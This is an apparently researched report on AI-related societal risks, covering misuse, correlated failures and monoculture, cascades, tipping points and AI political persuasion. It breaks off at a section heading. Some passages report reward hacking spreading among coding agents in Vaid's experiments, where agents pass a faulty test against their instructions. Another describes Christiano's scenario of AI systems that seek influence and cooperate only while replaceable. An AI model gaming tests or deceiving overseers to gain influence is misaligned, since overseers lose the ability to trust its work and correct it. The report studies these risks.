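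People are already using AI for several kinds of attack. Leong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* that Anthropic's misuse report includes state-sponsored malware. The Irish Times describes University of Cambridge research that found Boko Haram militants using several chatbots for combat operations and weapons as well as propaganda. Such cases prove intent and access, but they don't show how often the attackers succeeded because of AI. Measuring that would require a comparison with similar attackers who lacked it.

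The evidence that AI makes attackers more capable is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological attacks, but most cyberattacks do far less damage than a pandemic could. To affect global outcomes, cyberattackers would probably have to hit critical infrastructure or a great many targets at once.

### How quickly access spreads

A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests and close accounts. It can't do either with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Users can alter such a model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't see what they do with it. A company can keep a dangerous capability from the public for roughly as long as open-weight models take to match the best closed ones.

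Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged the most capable models by an average of only four months since January 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. In October 2026, Lee and Barry estimated a longer lag of 6–7 months in hacking ability (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). General comparisons may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen.

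Someone who can download a model may not be able to run it. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) explains that Kimi K3 needs a cluster of specialised chips, and that the best open model small enough for a single server is further behind than the four months in its title. An attacker can rent Kimi K3 from a hosting company, but that company could monitor the use and stop it.

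### Restricting access or building resilience

Leading AI companies already restrict access. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their precautions in 2025, when they could no longer rule out that their models might help untrained people develop biological weapons. All three also vet users who want the most advanced capabilities. The journalist Derek Thompson argues that AI may justify going further, with extraordinary rules that stop companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous.

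Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such rules would be burdensome and would delay the spread of a capability by only a few months. Controls on nuclear weapons work, as far as they do, because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI has no equivalent barrier because its methods are widely known. To hold back a capability for longer, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps license every release. They fear that this would give the government permanent power over what people may build and publish, and that a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could still defeat the restrictions.

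Restricting access is also politically difficult. In July 2026 the White House suggested that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models, which it alleged were illicitly copied from American ones. @IT reports that within about a week, 235 companies had signed a letter against restrictions on open models.

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience to attacks, and their main precedent is computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet, people responded by paying researchers to report flaws, improving operating systems and distributing repairs more effectively, rather than by banning computers. Tools that find flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders have made good use of them. Kapoor and Narayanan now want the same help for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies.

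Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the earlier transition was rough, and that for a while teenagers could bring down major websites. Society could learn from many failed defences because each failure was survivable. The comparison is weaker for biological attacks, because if one attack could kill millions, there might be no chance to learn. They also concede that the American government is bad at getting many agencies to act together, which resilience requires.

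But a delay of a few months can help a lot if defenders use the time. Suppose a million people have access and *p* is one in a million. Holding a model back for four months cuts the risk in the first year from 63% to 49%. The risk in the second year is 63% again without better defences, or 39% if defenders have halved *p* by then. Software makers can often repair a flaw in four months, although a small hospital may take longer to install the repair. New vaccine factories take years to build, so a short delay helps less against biological threats.

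Biological attacks have a physical bottleneck because attackers need materials. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make synthetic DNA for everyone else, and Kapoor and Narayanan want better screening of orders. The United States imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA in 2026, according to Homeland Security News Wire. Britain is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* (2026). Screening DNA orders can stop even an attacker who has downloaded a model that no company controls, because it restricts access to materials rather than to AI.

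## When many institutions depend on the same AI systems

AI could also do widespread damage without anyone intending harm, if many institutions rely on it and it fails for all of them at once. Such a correlated failure could come from a model or supplier they all use, training data shared by different models, or an event that different systems react to in the same way.

Failures can do far more harm when they are correlated, even if each institution's own risk stays the same. For example, if each of 100 hospitals loses its diagnostic AI on one day in 100, and the failures are independent, about one hospital is without it on a typical day and the others can take its urgent cases. If all 100 hospitals use the same service, the average number of failures is the same, but they all happen on the same day, when no hospital can help another.

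### The CrowdStrike update

The clearest recent example involved security software rather than AI. In July 2024 CrowdStrike, which sells this software to large organisations, sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Yet TechTarget reports that it halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies. One estimate put the direct loss to the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, at $5.4 billion.

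The damage was so large because, as Microsoft explains, many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. If the update had crashed 8.5 million machines chosen at random, a typical hospital or airline would have lost fewer than one computer in 100 and kept operating. The damage was also worse because spare computers were little use if they ran the same software and had received the same update.

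A supplier's market share is therefore a poor guide to the danger. Amazon's cloud service, which rents out computing power, had 37.7% of spending in its market in 2024, according to TechTarget's *If technology breaks, can you keep your business running?*. Preliminary estimates of insured losses from its October 2025 outage ranged from $38 million to $581 million. Insured losses are only part of the total, so these estimates don't prove that the outage did less harm than CrowdStrike's update. But nobody could have predicted the scale of either from the number of customers alone.

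### Ten lenders

An invented example shows how similarity affects people who are looking for an alternative. Ten lenders each wrongly reject 10% of sound applicants, people who would have repaid. Suppose that *k* of the lenders share one model, and the rest make their mistakes independently. The lenders that share a model make one decision between them, which leaves 11 − *k* independent decisions. The chance that all ten reject a sound applicant is:

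P = 0.1^(11 − k)

| Lenders sharing a model | Independent decisions | Chance of rejection by all ten | People shut out per million sound applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | One in a million | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | One in a thousand | 1,000 |
| 9 | 2 | One in a hundred | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1 | One in ten | 100,000 |

If five of ten lenders share an AI model, almost nobody loses access to credit. When nine share it and the tenth joins them, another 90,000 people per million lose access, so most of the protection comes from the last lenders to remain independent.

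A lender checking its own accuracy would not notice the problem, because it wrongly rejects 10% of sound applicants in every row. To find it, someone would have to follow the same applicants across lenders.

An alternative system protects people only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose nine lenders share a model that wrongly rejects 10% of applicants, and the tenth builds its own model from similar data, which repeats half of those wrongful rejections. An applicant then has a 5% chance of being wrongly rejected by all ten lenders. The chance would be 1% if the tenth model also wrongly rejected 10% of applicants but its errors were independent of the shared model's.

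### How a better model can make decisions worse

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole harvest if every field grows the same variety. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock.

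In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or with a more accurate algorithm that both can use. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, there are some algorithms that each firm gains by using whatever the other does, even though both firms would do better if neither used them. The first condition is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. The second condition is that the firm choosing second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

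In a small example of how this can happen, one of three candidates is outstanding. Recruiters rank that person first 50% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. When either is wrong, the outstanding candidate is equally likely to come second or third.

| Who uses the algorithm | Each firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate | Chance that either firm does |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 40.6% | 81.3% |
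| One firm | 47.5% with the algorithm, 37.5% without | 85% |
| Both firms | 40% | 80% |

A firm improves its own chances by using the algorithm, whether or not its rival does, so both use it and end up slightly worse off than if neither had. This happens because the second firm to choose takes the next name on their shared ranking, whereas a separate ranking could have helped it spot someone the first firm had overlooked.

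The loss in this example is small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves that in a model of this kind, firms acting in their own interest always achieve at least half of the best possible total value, however many firms and sources of advice there are. The paper calls this limit on the loss reassuring, although losing half the value would still be serious.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

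Buying from different suppliers helps only if their models fail in different cases. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) divides how often several systems all fail the same person by how often this would happen by chance. If two lenders each wrongly reject 10% of applicants and their errors are independent, both will wrongly reject the same applicant 1% of the time. If this happens 5% of the time instead, the ratio is five.

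Bommasani and colleagues trained groups of models on German credit records and American census data. Models trained on the same people's records usually failed the same individuals more often than models trained on separate samples, although they were about equally accurate. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt for particular tasks, had mixed effects. Image classifiers built on a shared one were less alike in their failures than classifiers trained from scratch on a smaller dataset. Institutions with the same supplier therefore won't necessarily make the same mistakes, because much depends on how each one adapts the model.

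Commercial products also tend to fail on the same inputs. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) drew on a three-year audit of nine systems, three for each of three tasks, such as recognising spoken commands. Within a task, the rate at which all three systems failed on the same input was often about half the best system's failure rate. If the best system failed in 10% of cases and the others in 20% each, independent errors would make all three fail in 0.4% of cases, but this pattern implies 5%.

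*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of language models from many companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they had different developers and designs. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, but if the pattern has held, the best models now available are also among the most likely to make the same mistakes as each other.

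Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement, though, because some questions are hard for everyone and some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any measure of excess agreement depends on what the researcher counts as independence, and on which models and questions they include. The 60% figure shows that models share mistakes but not how much of this comes from similar training, although the cause makes little difference to someone whom every model gets wrong.

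Copies of a single model are much worse as a check on one another. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten agents running on the same model bet on the answers to 50 questions. The correlation between their errors, ρ, was about 0.68, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

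effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.5. If a bank used a thousand copies of this model to check a loan, it would get the equivalent of fewer than two independent opinions.

Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared errors would affect job applicants. Twenty firms advertised the same job, and each interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the firms ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If all the firms used one model, 75% would get none. When each firm picked one of 20 language models at random, the figure fell to about 20%, still far above the 0.3% from random ranking. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so 20% overstates the harm.

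### The defence of monoculture

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the fear of exclusion is mostly mistaken. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm, though sharing one changes which ten. The ten-lender example gives a different result because each lender approves everyone above a fixed standard, so a more varied market makes more loans. Hedden and Raghavan think real lending is closer to hiring, since lenders have limited money to lend.

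Kim and colleagues' work partly supports them. In a second simulation, with a fixed number of jobs, successful applicants got jobs they liked better when all the firms used one model, because each applicant had several offers. Firms as a group hired the best people when each used the latest model from a different company. Those models had more errors in common than a random selection would, but their greater accuracy outweighed this.

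The argument about fixed numbers fits jobs better than loans, because a bank that turns away creditworthy borrowers can buy government bonds with the money. It fits safety failures even less well, because when a hospital's AI misses a case of sepsis, no other patient gains a diagnosis. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to later research.

They point out that people's errors aren't independent either. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents, so replacing many managers with one algorithm may reduce diversity less than it seems to. Discrimination may be easier to find and correct in a single algorithm. A single algorithm could also combine many judgements. In their simulations, an algorithm that averaged the firms' separate estimates chose better candidates than the firms did on their own. They concede that collecting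 all those estimates may be impractical. But averaging doesn't help if the combined system goes offline, because everyone still depends on it.

The objection they find most compelling is that institutions sharing an algorithm may never discover its mistakes. If every lender rejects a certain kind of borrower, none sees such a borrower repay. In their simulations, groups with separate algorithms were more likely to find out which of two options was better, partly because when one algorithm stopped choosing an option, another could still try it. A shared error can therefore last longer as well as affect more people.

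### The Flash Crash

Finance has the longest history of automated systems failing together. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell almost 1,000 points, about 9%, and recovered much of the loss within half an hour.

The two American market regulators traced the crash to an investment firm's program that was selling $4.1 billion of futures, contracts whose value follows share prices. The program adjusted its selling speed to trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. Other traders withdrew, leaving few buyers. Prices began to recover after an automatic safeguard paused futures trading for five seconds. Prosecutors later also blamed a London trader's fake orders, and economists still disagree about how much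 each cause contributed.

These programs had different owners and designs, but they failed together because they reacted to the same market and to each other. Having several suppliers would not have prevented that. A pause in trading did help, and regulators later introduced circuit breakers that pause trading in individual shares. The crash did little lasting damage to the wider economy, so it is better evidence of how fast automated failures can spread than of how much harm they do.

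People also herd without AI, and any estimate of the danger from AI has to allow for that. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) describes a small number of hedge funds pursuing similar strategies in government bonds. After war broke out in the Middle East, some sold positions that many of them held, and markets absorbed the sales. Hedge funds' net borrowing against British government bonds fell by 21%, or £19 billion.

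### What financial regulators have measured

In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of British financial firms said they used AI. Only 2% of the uses they reported involved fully autonomous decisions. The three most common model suppliers made up 44% of the model suppliers that firms named. The survey counted uses rather than decisions, so a program that sorts email could count the same as one that approves mortgages.

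In March 2026 the Bank of England's committee judged that financial firms were not yet using generative AI or AI agents in a way that would pose systemic risk. It expected the risks to increase, perhaps rapidly, because firms intended to use more advanced AI.

Evidence for the danger of AI agents herding still comes mostly from theory and simulation. Breeden (2026) explains in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, that the Bank is working with foreign counterparts to simulate AI agents trading in financial markets and learn when they would behave alike and make a crisis worse. Such simulations can identify dangerous conditions, but they can't show how close real markets are to them.

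To find that out, regulators would need to know which firms depend on which models, but they have little information about this. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring adoption of artificial intelligence and related vulnerabilities in the financial sector* (2025) notes that global technology companies control more of the AI supply chain than before, although competition in hardware has grown. The board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, assesses reliance on a supplier by how critical its service is, how concentrated the market is, and how easily customers could replace it. Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reports the board's view that monitoring is at an "early stage", and that dependence on suppliers and correlations between markets are particularly hard to track. In the ten-lender example, regulators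 would need this information to tell whether the risk was one in a million or one in ten.

Britain has a legal regime for overseeing suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The Treasury Committee wanted the government to bring the major AI and cloud companies under it by the end of 2026. It also accused the Bank of England of a "wait and see" approach to AI. Breeden rejects the accusation and lists the Bank's research, guidance and meetings with firms. When she wrote in April, the government had not yet designated any suppliers under the regime.

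### A cascade of automation failures

In his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described how correlated failure might become a global catastrophe, something far worse than a bank failure or a day without flights. In his scenario, society has handed so much to automated systems that it could not recover if they failed together. A shock, such as a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster, then exposes a few systems to conditions unlike any in their training, and they behave badly. This makes conditions even more unusual for other systems, which also fail, and frightened people make further mistakes.

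The scenario needs wide reliance on AI, the loss of any manual fallback, and a trigger that affects many systems together. A simple model shows how these interact. Suppose that each failed system makes *R* others fail on average. If *R* is below 1, the cascade dies out, and the expected total is:

total failures = initial failures / (1 − R)

Ten initial failures become 20 in total if *R* is 0.5, and 100 if it is 0.9. If *R* is above 1, failures can keep spreading until no connected systems are left. Wider reliance raises *R* because more systems depend on each one. Manual fallback lowers it. If each failure would bring down 1.2 other systems, but staff can take over in half of those cases, *R* falls to 0.6 and ten failures become 25. Losing the fallback could therefore allow a previously contained accident to keep spreading, even if nobody adopted any more AI.

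Wide reliance is the easiest of the three conditions to foresee, and the CrowdStrike update shows that a shared trigger can be ordinary. The evidence that institutions will lose their fallback is weaker. In 2024 technicians could repair the computers by hand, with instructions from the supplier, and most services came back within days. An institution that had used AI in place of staff for a decade might have nobody left who knew the work, but the damage could be global only if many institutions let that happen.

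Permanent damage requires more than an accidental cascade, because nothing would resist the repairs after an accident, and people have rebuilt after wars that destroyed far more than software. In Christiano's scenario, some AI systems have learned to seek influence. They cooperate while people could still replace them, and stop once a breakdown makes that impossible. The case for an irreversible catastrophe therefore depends heavily on whether AI systems would develop such goals. Christiano's essay makes this plausible but gives no estimate of how much automation it would take.

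### Containing failures

Institutions can contain many failures by keeping alternatives, releasing updates in stages and practising how to work without the AI system. Each measure has drawbacks. If nine lenders share a cheap and accurate model, a tenth that keeps its own must bear the whole expense, while much of the benefit goes to people the other nine have wrongly rejected. The tenth lender may gain some good customers this way, as Hedden and Raghavan expect, but it has no reason to consider the full public benefit of its independence. Regulators may therefore have to require or pay for the last remaining alternatives.

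Releasing updates in stages is a cheaper way to limit the damage from a fault. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty update to 1% of the machines it eventually crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. This works when a fault appears quickly, but one that appears only under unusual conditions can pass every stage and reach everyone.

Microsoft's email and office services failed around the world in November 2026, partly because of a hidden defect in a network fix that the company had begun installing over the summer. The defect combined with a surge in traffic and reduced server capacity, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026).

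The Microsoft outage was one of several within about a week. A fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, and JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency also had failures. Investigations so far have found neither a common cause nor evidence that AI was to blame, although the failures looked correlated. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) reports that the government and the companies saw no sign of a link or a cyberattack, and that Microsoft ruled out AI as the source of its outage. TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026) points out that the official explanations were quite different. They included a software bug at JPMorgan Chase and a botched internal update at Apple.

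AI may still have had an indirect role in at least one case. AI tools now find software flaws much faster, and organisations have to repair them before attackers can use them. Microsoft's security release for November 2026 fixed 1,235 flaws, compared with 63 a year earlier. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed the National Security Agency's outage to a repair of this kind, although the agency mentioned only routine maintenance. Observer's columnist, who advises technology executives, suspects that pressure to make repairs quickly contributed to some of the other outages, but has no inside knowledge of them.

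If that suspicion is right, AI can make many institutions act at once, even those that don't use it. When an AI tool finds a flaw in a widely used program, everyone who runs the program has to install the same repair at about the same time. Updating in stages also becomes risky, because the machines updated last remain open to attack while the first ones test the repair.

Manual fallback works whatever caused the failure, including causes nobody foresaw. But it is the easiest protection to lose, because it looks like waste in years without a failure. It also rarely replaces the whole service. For example, an airline whose staff can check in passengers on paper at a tenth of the normal speed will still have to cancel most of its flights.

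## How small a share of users or agents can shift a population

People often adopt opinions, habits and conventions after seeing others do so, whereas a shared supplier's failure can make all its customers fail at once without any of them influencing the others. A change that spreads from person to person can have a tipping point, beyond which it spreads on its own. If AI can start such a change, a fairly small group of users or agents might alter how a whole society behaves.

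### Thresholds in a crowd

The standard account comes from Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), which describes an imaginary crowd on the edge of a riot. Each person has a threshold, the proportion of the crowd that has to join before they will. Instigators have a threshold of zero and riot even if nobody else does. Someone with more to lose from an arrest may wait until 80% or 90% of the crowd has joined.

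Suppose that each of 100 people will join a riot once a certain number of others are rioting, and that these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 starts, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, then the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would riot alone, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two others. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, so the two crowds would look almost identical in a survey.

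Real crowds are probably less fragile than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in how individuals behave can make the outcome more predictable. If anyone in the stalled crowd joins on a whim, there are two rioters, so the people with thresholds of 2 join and the riot spreads.

The share needed to start a change depends on how thresholds vary, as well as on their average. Suppose that in two towns of 100 people, the average resident will take up a new habit once 30 others have. In the first town everyone's threshold is 30, so 30 activists have to move in before any resident takes up the habit. In the second, half the residents have a threshold of 10 and half have a threshold of 50. Ten activists win over the first half, which brings the number of people with the habit to 60, and the other half follow.

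A small group's influence also depends on who sees its members. Ten activists in a town of 1,000 are 1% of the population, and a resident who watched the whole town would hardly notice them. But to a resident with ten acquaintances, three of them activists, the share looks like 30%. Activists who all live on one street may therefore convert the street but get no further, because its residents know few people elsewhere.

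### Committed minorities among people and models

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, looked for a tipping point among real people. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random and showed each pair a picture of a face, which both people then named. Each pair earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then brought in a committed minority who always used a different name, whatever the others did.

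In five groups the minority made up less than 25%, and on average only 6% of the other participants were using the name it promoted by the end. In the other five it made up 25% to 31%, and at least 72% of the others switched. In one pair of groups, a single extra minority member made the difference between failure and success.

Centola and colleagues warn that the tipping point is not always 25%. In their model, it is lower when people remember fewer past encounters and slightly higher when they are biased towards the old convention. Estimates from earlier theories ranged from 10% to 40%.

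In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) played a similar game with AI agents. They filled each population with copies of one language model, usually 24, and rewarded agents for choosing the same letter as their partner. Once every agent used one letter, committed agents began to always choose another. The share of committed agents that could overturn the convention depended on the model and the letter, ranging from 2% for Llama 3 (one agent in a population of 48) to 67% for the older Llama 2.

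Agents choosing for the first time showed no clear preference between the two letters, but each population developed one as its agents reacted to each other's choices. A small minority of committed agents could overturn a convention of using the less favoured letter, but a convention of using the favoured one was much harder to overturn. Copies of Llama 3.1 abandoned the less favoured letter even without any committed agents. The exact shares are out of date, since newer models have replaced all those tested. But the experiment gives a good reason to test agents in groups, because testing a single agent would not have revealed the preference that made some conventions easy to overturn.

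### Cheating among AI agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied the spread of reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a good score by exploiting flaws in how people measure its work. Agents had to write code that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty, so no correct program could pass them all. An agent could accept the failure, report the fault, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code that gave the answer the faulty test expected.

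Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network always cheated, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Among the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

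Nearly a third of one 256-agent network cheated, but the single planted cheater did not cause all of that cheating. About 21 agents (11%) cheated in the first round, and the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of those agents must have started cheating independently. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing only honest teammates whose code had failed the faulty test. The spread also depended on the task. Vaid used two programming problems in the networks, and agents never cheated on one of them in 3,055 submissions, so part of the gap between 44% and 2% may come from the problem rather than the neighbours.

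Smaller experiments isolate the influence better, because Vaid controlled what each agent saw. Seeing one cheat that the system had marked as accepted raised the share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated from 9% to 86%. Among GPT-5.6 Terra agents, the share rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In Granovetter's terms, some models have a threshold of about one teammate, while others have one higher than anything Vaid tried. An owner who switched models could therefore make a population of agents much more or less resistant to cheating.

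Honest agents could slow the spread by posting warnings about the faulty test. These warnings held cheating in the networks to 12% instead of 30%. Warnings worked much better if they came early. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabeled cheat, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted the cheat.

### From small games to societies

These shares do not transfer directly to a country. In Centola and colleagues' experiment, players lost money whenever they disagreed with a partner and had no reason to care which name won, whereas people may keep a religion or a party loyalty even when they suffer greatly for it. The players also could not organise against the minority, pass a law or join another group. They met at random, whereas societies divide into communities that have little contact with one another. This separation can protect a minority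 view in one community and stop it from reaching the next.

AI users also differ from a committed minority because they want different things and most of them aren't trying to convert anyone. A single chatbot that promoted the same view in millions of conversations would be a closer equivalent. Its power to start a wider change would depend on how many people talked to it and how much each conversation changed their views.

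### How far a conversation with AI moves people

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and raised agreement with the position by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a message it had written.

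Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims in a conversation, but the settings that made them most persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. A small downloadable model optimised for persuasion did at least as well as a version of GPT-4o. This suggests that many groups could build a persuasive chatbot but would find it harder to get an audience for it.

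American voters moved less when the subject was a presidential candidate. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments in which Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100. Political advertising probably shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The effects were larger among about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles, according to Scientific American. They reached double digits in Massachusetts on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, about which many voters may have had weaker opinions. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to an ordinary campaign.

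AI can also beat skilled human persuaders in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared for them. The AI shifted people's views 4.6 points further. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, so it seems to persuade better by supplying more claims in the time available.

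*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that chatbots could get people to sign petitions and donate money, but their effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated. A chatbot that is good at changing opinions may therefore be poor at getting people to vote.

### What a small shift does to an election

Suppose that 20% of voters discuss an election with a chatbot that favours one candidate, and that 3% of those voters switch to that candidate. Then 0.6% of all voters have changed sides. The favoured candidate's share of the vote rises by 0.6 percentage points and the rival's falls by 0.6, so the margin between them moves by 1.2 points. With a million voters, 6,000 people switch and the margin moves by 12,000 votes. In a two-candidate race:

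change in margin = 2 × share of voters exposed × net share of them who switch

| Voters exposed | Net share who switch | Change in vote share (points) | Change in margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 20% | 1% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 3% | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 3% | 1.5 | 3 |

A shift of 1.2 points decides the election if the candidate it helps would otherwise have lost by less than that. In 2016 Donald Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than 0.8 points each, and would have lost the presidency without them. About 39,000 people switching sides in the right places would have reversed the result. But a candidate losing by 52% to 48% would still lose after a shift of 1.2 points.

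The shift is also too small for an ordinary poll to detect, because in a sample of 1,000 people, chance alone can move a candidate's share by three points. AI could therefore decide a close election without anyone being able to prove it.

Both inputs are guesses, and both are probably too high. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) cites a survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots, and 42% of those users searched for information with them. That is about 21% of adults, but many of them never ask about politics, and a chatbot that answers political questions may not favour either side. A shift of 3 points on a 100-point scale also doesn't mean that 3% of people switch, because someone whose support for a candidate rises from 30 to 33 will probably still vote for the other one.

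Campaigns that contact voters with AI have reached far fewer than 20% of voters. In Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election, a group supporting Chris Taylor used an AI system to text more than a million voters, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. Wisconsin Public Radio reports that the group targeted people it had identified as undecided. The texts led to just over 10,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 voters texted. If 3% of those people switched to Taylor, the campaign gained about 300 votes in a race that Taylor won by a large margin.

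WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* reports that another company had a similar response rate, with 2.5 million messages leading to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. At that rate, texting could not have reversed the 2016 result. If 3% of people switched after a conversation, persuading 39,000 would take 1.3 million conversations, which would require more than 100 million texts, but only about 14 million people voted in the three states.

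AI may still make campaigning cheaper. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 for each voter it persuades, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving would help a campaign without changing the election much.

Chatbots that only inform people may not change how people vote. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters a chatbot that answered questions using the official guide to the state's 2024 ballot measures, and gave others an ordinary digital guide. Voters with the chatbot answered detailed questions better, but it had no clear effect on how they voted or whether they reported voting.

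### Fading effects, voluntary exposure and rival messages

The effects of persuasion fade, though not immediately. In the 2025 British experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people again after a median of ten months and found that AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If two thirds of those who switch in the voting example have returned to their old candidate by election day, the margin moves by 0.4 points instead of 1.2. Fading matters much more for a single conversation months before the vote than for one in the final week. It may also matter less if people talk to the same chatbot every day, but nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

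Another objection is that the experiments paid people to talk about politics with a machine, and the response to campaign texts suggests that few would otherwise bother. But someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot about a candidate may get a slanted answer they didn't ask for and may not think of it as persuasion. When NPR tested five popular chatbots, all at first declined to recommend candidates, but four listed candidates to vote for after two or three prompts. Campaigns have also begun to write web pages specifically for chatbots to find and repeat, which can reach voters who would ignore campaign texts.

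Rival messages can also cancel each other out. If one side's AI persuades 3% of the people exposed and the other side's persuades 2%, the net shift is one percentage point. This cancelling probably prevents most large swings, because each party soon adopts methods that work for the other. It offers less protection if both parties depend on the same few AI companies. As Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out, a supplier could favor one side by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access to them.

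Chatbots' mistakes may also shift an election without anyone intending it. According to NPR, a study found that 5.9% of chatbots' answers about how to vote contained errors that could mislead a voter, such as a wrong deadline. If one party's supporters rely on chatbots more than the other's, that party would lose more votes to these errors.

### Whether the effect reaches people who do not use AI

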